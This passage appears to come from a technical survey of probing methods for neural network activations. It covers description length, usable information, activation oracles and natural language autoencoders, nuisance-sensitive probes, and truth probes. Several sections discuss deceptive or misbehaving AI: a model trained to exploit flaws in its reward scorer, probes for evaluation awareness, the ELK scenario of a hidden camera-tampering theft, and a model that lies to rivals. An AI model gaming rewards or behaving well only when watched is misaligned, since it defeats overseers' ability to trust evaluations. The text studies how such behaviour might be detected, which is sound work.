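Alice can also avoid sending the probe. She sends a first batch of labels without one, she and Bob train identical probes on that batch, and she uses the trained probe to send the next batch in fewer bits. In another invented example, she has 1,000 labels and sends the first 100 at 1 bit each. On layer A, 100 labels are enough to train a probe that is 90% accurate, so the other 900 take 422 bits and the total is 522. On layer B, a probe trained on 100 labels is no better than guessing, so the next 400 labels take 400 bits. With 500 labels the probe reaches 95%, and the last 500 take 143 bits, for a total of 643. The total is smaller when a probe can learn quickly from the activations. In Voita and Titov's experiments,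 both versions gave similar results, which suggests that the same regularity allows a probe to be small and to learn from little data.

Description length still depends on the type of probe and the way its weights are encoded, which Alice and Bob must agree on beforehand. *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against complexity without choosing a single trade-off between them. A probe is on the frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. In the example with layers A and B, both probes are on the frontier, because one is simpler and the other more accurate. A representation's overall score is the area under its frontier, and calculating that area requires an upper limit on complexity.

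Hewitt and colleagues make the choice of probe part of the definition. They build on a theory of usable information, which measures how much a given family $V$ of probes can learn about the concept:

$$I_V(h \to C) = H_V(C) - H_V(C \mid h).$$

$H_V(C \mid h)$ is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that probes in the family can approach when they have the activations, and $H_V(C)$ is the lowest without them. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a narrower family, a calculation can increase usable information. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether two inputs match. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a linear probe on the raw inputs can do no better than guess "same" or "different", so the usable information is 0 bits. A linear probe on the first layer's output can answer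 perfectly, so the usable information there is 1 bit.

The same researchers also changed how to compare activations with a baseline. Suppose a layer represents parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. An ordinary probe would do worse on this layer than on plain word vectors, even though the layer contains something that the word vectors lack. Conditional probing gives the probe both, then subtracts its performance with the word vectors alone:

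$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]),$$

where $B$ is the baseline and 0 stands in for the missing activations. In ELMo, the usual comparison put the first layer ahead of the second on parts of speech by 0.20 bits to 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that much of the difference between those layers came from how easily a probe could recognise the word. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the upper layers, but only the part already available from the word vectors did so. Conditioning made no difference to the results for sentiment.

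### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can score poorly because the information is missing or because it is in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Experiments on sentence structure suggest the second explanation in at least one case. Linguists represent a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat that I saw slept", "cat" and "slept" are one link apart, although three words separate them. The structural probe, introduced in 2019, is a linear transformation of the activations, trained to make the distances between words match their distances in the tree.

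White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the linear comparison between words with several nonlinear ones while keeping the number of trainable weights the same. One of these, the radial basis function, computes a similarity that decreases exponentially with squared distance. It recovered syntax trees significantly better than the linear probe in all six languages tested. They conclude that the network encodes at least some syntactic information nonlinearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found the radial basis function more effective than a linear probe on BERT.

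Both probes had the same number of weights, so the improvement can't come from a larger probe, and the number of weights doesn't capture the difference between them. White and colleagues speculate that the nonlinear probe works better because it resembles BERT's attention layers, which also apply an exponential function when they compare words. If they are right, a linear probe can miss information that the network can use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network organises information. On that view, when a linear probe fails, it refutes the hypothesis that the concept is linearly available, but the network may still represent the concept in another way.

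### Language models as probes

The most powerful probes now in use produce answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They report that these oracles work on kinds of data absent from their training and match or beat other interpretability methods at auditing models. Researchers no longer need to choose a list of concepts and train a probe for each. But the language model that decodes the activations, often called a verbaliser, may have billions of weights and has learned a great deal about the world, so it could easily answer from what it has learned rather than from the activations.

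*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verbalisers reveal information from activations beyond the input text. A common benchmark has the verbaliser use activations to answer factual questions, such as what currency a country uses. A version of the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 trained to read activations got 64% right, and so did the ordinary model when given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the verbaliser got 61% and text alone got 68%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text matched the verbaliser on most of the six categories of question. A verbaliser can therefore score well on this benchmark by extracting only the input text from the activations.

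To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as nationality and favourite food, and taught these facts to the model they were studying but not to the verbaliser. When both the names and the attributes were made up, two verbalisation methods scored 0% on all six attributes. In another version, the researchers shuffled realistic attributes so that they no longer fitted the people's names. The verbaliser's answers matched the original stereotypes more often than the shuffled facts the studied model had learned.

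The zeros alone aren't conclusive. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time, so the activations may have held little that any decoder could extract. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study, and the verbaliser then gave the invented answers 12–50% of the time, depending on the attribute and the method. It may have recalled these answers or guessed among them, but it can't have read them from the activations, because the model under study had never encountered them.

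Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions that are hard to answer by reconstructing the text. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the earlier part, and asked about the later part. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435 and made its answers less vague. They also found some evidence that oracles extract more than text. An oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens was better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning than an ordinary model given the whole text. But when they trained oracles further on narrow tasks, where the target is a single, well-defined concept, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, despite being larger decoders.

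### Explanations that identify an activation

A verbaliser can guess an answer from the question it is asked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method without this cue, the natural language autoencoder. A verbaliser describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. The researchers trained both models to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations of several Claude models.

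Editing a description can change the model's behaviour in the expected way. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and the researchers acknowledge that the training objective does not require the descriptions to be accurate.

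Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

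*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment from summer 2026, shows that false descriptions can still allow a fairly good reconstruction of a model's activations. Before the main training, the method needs example descriptions, which Claude normally writes from the text. The researchers trained one autoencoder on ordinary descriptions and another on descriptions that Claude had made deliberately false. Both reconstructed activations of the small model Qwen2.5-7B almost equally well, accounting for 70% and 68% of the variance. But only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The first figure had fallen from 21% during the main training. One possible explanation is that most descriptions, including the false ones, correctly quoted the last word or so of the text, which may be enough for a fair reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder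 did better, with 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible.

The source of a correct description can also be uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, using invented research that described those flaws. With an autoencoder, an AI agent investigating the model could discover this without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so it had already learned about the invented research. The idea could have come from the verbaliser's own weights, as in the experiment with invented people. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activations mattered too. The source matters when the description is used to name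 an activation, though it may not matter to an auditor.

Researchers have begun to change the training and the checks accordingly. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction, and found that this limited the growth of unsupported claims while keeping the descriptions useful. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the source text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions from that text alone. People can inspect the recovered text to see what the answer rests on, but because the method relies on the input text, it can't reveal much about what the network has done with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description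 separately and also uses newly trained linear probes to read the activation, because a good overall reconstruction may hide false claims.

### Simple probes and correlated concepts

Limiting a decoder's complexity helps to establish whether the network or the decoder computed the result. The same reason applies to limiting the complexity of the maps used in interchange interventions, and to proposals to penalise complexity in probes for truth. But limiting complexity doesn't help to decide which of two names to give a feature.

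Suppose one activation in a network equals $T + 0.5N$, the reviewer's verdict on service plus half the verdict on food. A probe for service needs only one weight and a cut-off at 0.75. It is too simple to memorise random labels, so its selectivity is high, and Alice can send it in a few bits. If half the reviews praise the service, the activation contains 1 bit of linearly usable information about service, which is the maximum. An activation equal to $T$ alone would get the same results, because in both cases the network has already separated good service from bad.

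Conditional probing with food as the baseline doesn't distinguish the two activations either. If the food and service verdicts sometimes differ, a probe given $N$ can recover $T$ exactly from either activation. If they never differ, neither activation adds anything to the baseline. Descriptions in words have the same weakness. When food and service always agree, the mixed activation is 1.5 for good reviews and 0 for bad ones, and a reconstructor could recover it perfectly from "the service was good" or from "the food was good".

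A preference for simplicity can even select the worse probe. In the earlier example where the labelled reviews couldn't separate service from food, the penalty on large weights led to a service probe that responds more to food than to service.

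## Experiments with correlated attributes

Researchers can't separate service from food by preferring simple probes, so they have to separate them in the data. Psychologists have a similar problem with written tests. If a maths test consists of long word problems, weak readers get low marks, so the marks measure reading as well as maths. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take a score to measure. Part of that evidence is discriminant, which means that the score should not depend on other attributes when the target is held fixed.

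Holding the target fixed matters because many attributes really do go together. If restaurants with good service usually have good food, even a perfect service score will correlate with food. Discriminant validity requires only that reviews with the same verdict on service get the same average score, whatever the food was like. For a score $s$, a target $T$ and a nuisance attribute $N$, this means that for each value $t$ of the target,

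$$E[s \mid T=t,\ N=1] = E[s \mid T=t,\ N=0].$$

The mixed score $T + 0.5N$ doesn't meet this condition.

### Probes that succeed without the concept

A probe for a concept can be accurate even when nothing in the activations derives from that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained the language model RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only pairs without negation words such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence, so the task gave the model no reason to represent negation. They then trained probes to detect negation. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the correlation strengthened, because the probe could use contradiction as a substitute for negation.

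A network may also keep information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still predicted the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still better than guessing.

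Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use food even when service alone gives the right answer every time. They considered a favourable case in which some activations depend only on the concept, the others depend only on another attribute, and the concept's activations are enough for 100% accuracy. Their theorem concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression on such data tends to do this with enough training. They showed that such a probe gives the other attribute some weight if that attribute also predicts the label for the examples nearest the boundary.

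Four invented reviews show why. One activation records how good the service was, and the other records the food.

| Review | Service $z_1$ | Food $z_2$ | $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very good service, bad food | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Fairly bad service, bad food | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Very bad service, good food | −3 | 1 | −1 |

A probe that uses $z_1$ alone classifies every review correctly, with a margin of 1. The mixed score in the last column also classifies them all correctly, and its margin is $1/\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 1.41. A probe that maximises the margin therefore gives food as much weight as service. The verdicts on food and service agree in the borderline cases, which determine the boundary when a probe uses $z_1$ alone. They agree in only half of these reviews overall, so the equal weighting doesn't come from an overall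 correlation.

### Equally accurate probes

Ayal Klein, in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how large such effects are in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The study used four pairs of target and nuisance:

- service and food in restaurant reviews
- occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies
- negative sentiment and negation in Amazon reviews
- negative sentiment and first-person wording, such as "I" or "my", in Amazon reviews

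For each pair, Klein trained 70 linear probes, using ten variants of three standard methods at each of seven layers. The training data varied in how often the target and nuisance agreed, from 50% of texts (no correlation) to 90%. Agreement of 90% is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

To test the probes, Klein used edits intended to change only the nuisance. People had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. A language model wrote them for the other texts, for example by swapping a surgeon's pronouns and first name, or by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models, including the one that had written edits, then compared each edited text with the original without being told which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept only the edits that both models accepted, which were 93% of those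 to biographies but only 41% of those to restaurant reviews. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

The main measure, which we can call the nuisance shift, is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{average change in the score when an edit flips } N}{\text{average difference in the score between } T=1 \text{ and } T=0}.$$

A shift of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and a shift of 1 means they move it as much as a change in the target would. The mixed score $T + 0.5N$ has a shift of 0.5.

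The table gives the results for training data with 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Score | Edited attribute | Best AUROC, Qwen | Equivalent probes, Qwen | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
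| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Rewriting only what a review says about the food moved some "service" scores most of the way from bad service to good. The 65 equivalent probes for occupation were nearly perfect, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Placebo edits moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06, so the shifts aren't just a reaction to any change in wording.

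Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to the nuisance. Among probes whose AUROC was within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings, so the more accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive and sometimes more. Checking that a score responds to its target doesn't show whether it also responds to the nuisance. When people edited what a restaurant review said about service, every near-best probe's score moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the difference between good and bad service. When they edited what it said about food, the same probes' shifts ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

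Another test, on online comments, shows the possible harm. In the training data, toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, and other comments usually didn't. The best probes for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on data with the same correlation. When Klein tested them on comments with the correlation reversed, the AUROC of the near-best probes fell to between 0.29 and 0.43. An AUROC below 0.5 means that they usually gave harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

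### Where the sensitivity comes from

A probe might pick up a nuisance because the two attributes are correlated in ordinary language, or because they are correlated in the probe's training data. The two nuisances in the Amazon reviews help to distinguish these explanations. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. Raising the agreement in the training data from 50% to 90% increased the median shift by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation and by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person wording. The training data therefore made the probes sensitive to first-person wording even though ordinary reviews contain no such correlation.

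Removing the correlation from the training data removed most of the effect. With 50% agreement, the near-best probes for occupation and for sentiment had shifts within 0.08 of zero. The effect was harder to remove in the restaurant reviews, where shifts for food on Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. The median net shift was 0.07, but individual scores moved by a median of 0.25 if we ignore whether they went up or down. Some of the remaining effect probably comes from the model's geometry. The directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad service will respond to food even if its training data are balanced.

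### Choosing and correcting probes

Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can use them to choose a better probe. One method is to choose the probe that best ranks the texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For Qwen's service scores, this lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54 and the AUROC by only 0.012. The test is rough, because the mixed score $T + 0.5N$ would rank these texts perfectly, and so would a score that measured only how bad the food was. Researchers therefore also need to check ordinary accuracy.

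Another method is to erase the nuisance attribute before training the probe. Klein estimated how activations differ between good and bad food among reviews with the same verdict on service, removed that direction, and trained a logistic regression on what was left. When the candidates included these erased probes, using the disagreeing texts to choose a probe reduced the shift on Qwen to 0.34 for service and from 0.22 to 0.03 for occupation. The shift fell in all four settings and both models, though some sensitivity to food remained. Average AUROC dropped by at most 0.007.

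Comparing reviews with the same verdict on service protects the target during erasure. Kumar and colleagues tested a common method that instead trains an ordinary probe for the unwanted attribute, removes the probe's direction and repeats. Their theorem shows that such a probe may also use the target, so each removal can delete part of what researchers want to keep. They applied the method to a classifier that detected contradiction without using negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, the repeated removals eventually reduced the classifier to guessing, although removing only negation should have had no effect.

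These corrections work only for nuisances that someone has thought to label. The size of Klein's effects also depends on which edits count as successful. On the restaurant reviews, human labels confirmed 94% of the accepted edits, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. Across both models, near-best probes had shifts of 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits. Negation was especially hard to edit, since changing "not good" to "bad" may also make a review more negative. Two more language models rated 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty. The ranking of the probes stayed similar under every filter, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ is more secure than the exact numbers. That finding covers linear probes on two fairly small models.

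### More than one subspace for a concept

Many concepts have more than two values, so researchers look for a subspace with several directions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared ways of finding such a subspace in the language model BERT, using biographies of people in 28 professions. They trained one probe to predict profession and another to predict gender from each subspace. They then removed each subspace from the activations and trained another probe to predict profession from what remained.

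| Method | Profession, inside | Gender, inside | Profession, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 86.5% | 63.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0% | 73.4% | 63.0% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 73.4% | 30.0% |
| Principal components of class averages | 72.2% | 99.2% | 29.8% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 30.0% | 53.5% | 30.0% |

All four subspaces predict profession fairly well, but the accuracy of predicting gender from them ranges from 73% to 99%. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because knowing that someone is a nurse makes it likely that she is a woman. The test doesn't hold profession fixed, so we can't use it to measure exactly how much gender information is excessive. But 99% is too high to come from profession alone, since about 15% of the surgeons, for example, are women.

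The last column shows how much of the concept a method has missed. Logistic regression finds a subspace that predicts profession well, but a new probe can still predict profession from the rest of the activations with 63.8% accuracy. For gender, the direction found by logistic regression gives 99.3% accuracy, and the rest of the activations still gives 98.7%. LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, finds a gender direction that is just as accurate, but the rest of the activations then gives only 58.6%. A claim about "the gender direction", such as its angle to another concept, may therefore hold for the direction found by one method but not by another.

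Other studies have found similar differences between methods. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, used three standard methods to find a direction that separates two kinds of outcome. All three worked cleanly, but the average cosines between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Low cosines don't prove that any of the directions is wrong, because probe weights and differences between averages are different kinds of object. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared both for 150 probes across 25 tasks and found that the differences between averages were stable, while the weights varied with the questions used for training.

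### Safety classifiers that learn surface patterns

Developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on several language models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the collections used for training, but they detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

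To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still classified 63–92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Phrasing was a nuisance attribute, because harmful requests in the training data tended to have one style and harmless ones another. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

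A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original collections. This shows that the collections differ in wording, but not that the probes rely on those differences. The rewritten requests are stronger evidence because they keep the phrasing and change the meaning. *Position* (2026) reports similar false alarms from published probes for deception. Those probes often flagged openly sarcastic answers and lines that a model had translated or recited as an actor, although none of these involved an intention to deceive.

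Probes for "evaluation awareness" are meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. They matter because tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only during them. Researchers usually train these probes on exam-style benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. But it also classified 94.5% of ordinary messages as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and it missed every test question in a conversational format. Making the ordinary messages more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect.

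Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It recognised every conversational test question and misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted messages. This supports the finding that decorrelated training helps, but purpose was still correlated with source. The ordinary messages all came from one collection, ShareGPT, and the test questions came from others, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the content of ShareGPT messages rather than the purpose of a prompt.

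### Directions that depend on the prompt

The direction researchers find for a concept can depend on the prompts they write to produce it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined another way of measuring evaluation awareness, in which researchers put the same tasks into prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then take the difference between the average activations. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair of prompts, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. This is much higher than expected for random directions, so the pairs had something in common, but most of each direction was specific to its prompts.

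The choice of prompts also affected whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested, a question on which researchers had disagreed. On four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, one pair of prompts gave a correlation of 0.94 between the score and the logarithm of model size, and another gave −0.82. The two pairs used the same test announcement but different prompts for ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The conflicting published results both fell within the range of these correlations. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

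Part of the problem is that researchers take the layer with the best AUROC and ignore whether the direction points towards "test" or "ordinary use", which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well. Noël randomly swapped the labels used to build a direction, which removed its connection with testing. The resulting directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores for four models. The test prompts were also easy to recognise from their wording, since a classifier that only counted words separated them from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

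These results concern the measurement and don't show that models are unaware of being tested. One published finding, that the score rises with model size across 15 models, still held after the one correction Noël could apply to it. The main problem in comparing models is that different prompts rank them differently, so adding more test questions barely helps. Noël estimates that researchers need about nine pairs of prompts instead of one, even on a generous assumption about how much the models really differ.

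The direction a probe learns for truth can also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct. For tasks that required recalling facts, the directions learned under the two prompts were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers.

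## Probes for truth

For a truth probe, the most important nuisance attribute is whether a person would call the statement true. This attribute matches truth on every statement that people label correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish the two. They differ only on statements that people get wrong or can't check, which is where a truth probe would be most useful.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

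*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera would look fine in that video. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so its internal state must reflect the tampering somehow.

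To get at this information, a reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It is trained on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these scenes. The direct translator puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

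| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a doctored camera | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two scenes correctly, and both reporters get those right. If someone labels the last scene by watching the video, the label will be wrong and will favour the human simulator.

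A linear probe trained on true and false statements is a very simple reporter. It can act as a human simulator only if the activations contain a linear feature for what people would say. A language model may well have such a feature, since its training consists largely of predicting what people write.

### Preferring the simpler reporter

One proposal is to penalise complexity, because the direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator. The translator only has to map the predictor's representation of each human concept to that concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons.

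Christiano and colleagues reply that this depends on the predictor. Suppose it represents a room as physical fields, and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator must map fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and eventually molecules to people. Its complexity grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human. As a hypothetical example, if the simulator took a million bits to describe and each layer of translation took 300,000, the translator would be simpler than the simulator with three layers but more complex with four.

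They also consider other penalties, and find a counterexample to each:

- **Computation time.** The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator must do its own reasoning. But if the training questions are easy for a person, that reasoning is cheap, and finding the answer among a predictor's ten trillion variables may cost more.
- **Reliance on late results.** The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor works out earlier. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. What people will believe is then settled before the theft.
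- **Working with many predictors.** A translator gives gibberish when attached to the wrong predictor, and a simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. But a simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers for all the others. This check is cheap if the predictor is simple to describe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

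A counterexample needs only to be possible, however unlikely, so these arguments don't imply that real probes will simulate people. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that some method works in every case. But the arguments do show that a probe's simplicity doesn't guarantee that it tracks truth. A researcher who prefers linear probes for truth is assuming that the model's concepts are close to ours.

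### The same ambiguity in a real model

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, recreated the ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are identical, so a truth probe trained on these trials is also a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, and therefore

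$$\text{AUROC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUROC for the truth}.$$

After reward training, Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial tested. A probe trained on its ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the model still represented the truth despite the first probe's failure.

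The training data don't determine which quantity a probe will track. Jayabahu compared two probes on the same rival trials of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the prompt in use and the other under a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on ally trials, but 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials. The game is easier than the diamond problem because the prompt states the bit, so a probe may be reading a copy of it. Training on rival trials also requires their true labels. In the diamond problem, having such labels would mean already knowing what happened behind the doctored camera.

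### Early searches for a truth direction

One way to avoid copying human labels is to do without them. Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), with a method called contrast-consistent search. It completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Exactly one of the two should be true, so the probe minimises

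$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Properties other than truth also meet this requirement. Exactly one of the two answers agrees with what most people think, so a human simulator would pass. Any yes-or-no property of the question would work too. If the probe sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for questions that mention a city, and does the reverse for all others, both terms are zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They also added random words, or a fictional person's opinion of the film, to film reviews and found that the method often tracked the added word or opinion instead of the review's sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes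 the difference between "Yes" and "No" endings, then relies on knowledge being the most prominent difference left.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier probes trained with labels to separate true statements from false ones, and found that the probes failed on negated versions of the same statements.

Experiments with "quirky" models were more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually followed the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one, especially in middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. A direct translator needs this kind of generalisation. But the researchers had added Bob's errors to models that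 could already answer correctly, which may make the two answers unusually easy to separate.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes could transfer between unrelated subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes' accuracies on two Llama-2 models with those of a classifier that used only the wording.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
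|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The transfer from numbers to translations is impressive because the statements share almost no vocabulary. The other row shows how a probe can fail when its training data are too narrow. A "larger than" statement is true when the first number is larger, so a probe can learn to classify these statements just by comparing the numbers. It will then label true "smaller than" statements as false and false ones as true.

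### Why negation reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures under negation with two directions instead of one. In their model, the activations for a statement are

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ follows truth in both. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so $t_P$ records whether the city and country belong together.

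In affirmative statements, truth and belonging together are the same thing. Going from false to true moves the activations by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and a simple probe will point that way. In negated statements, the same change moves them by $2(t_G - t_P)$. If the two directions are perpendicular, the probe's response is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

The probe therefore works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer, and gets them backwards if $t_P$ is longer.

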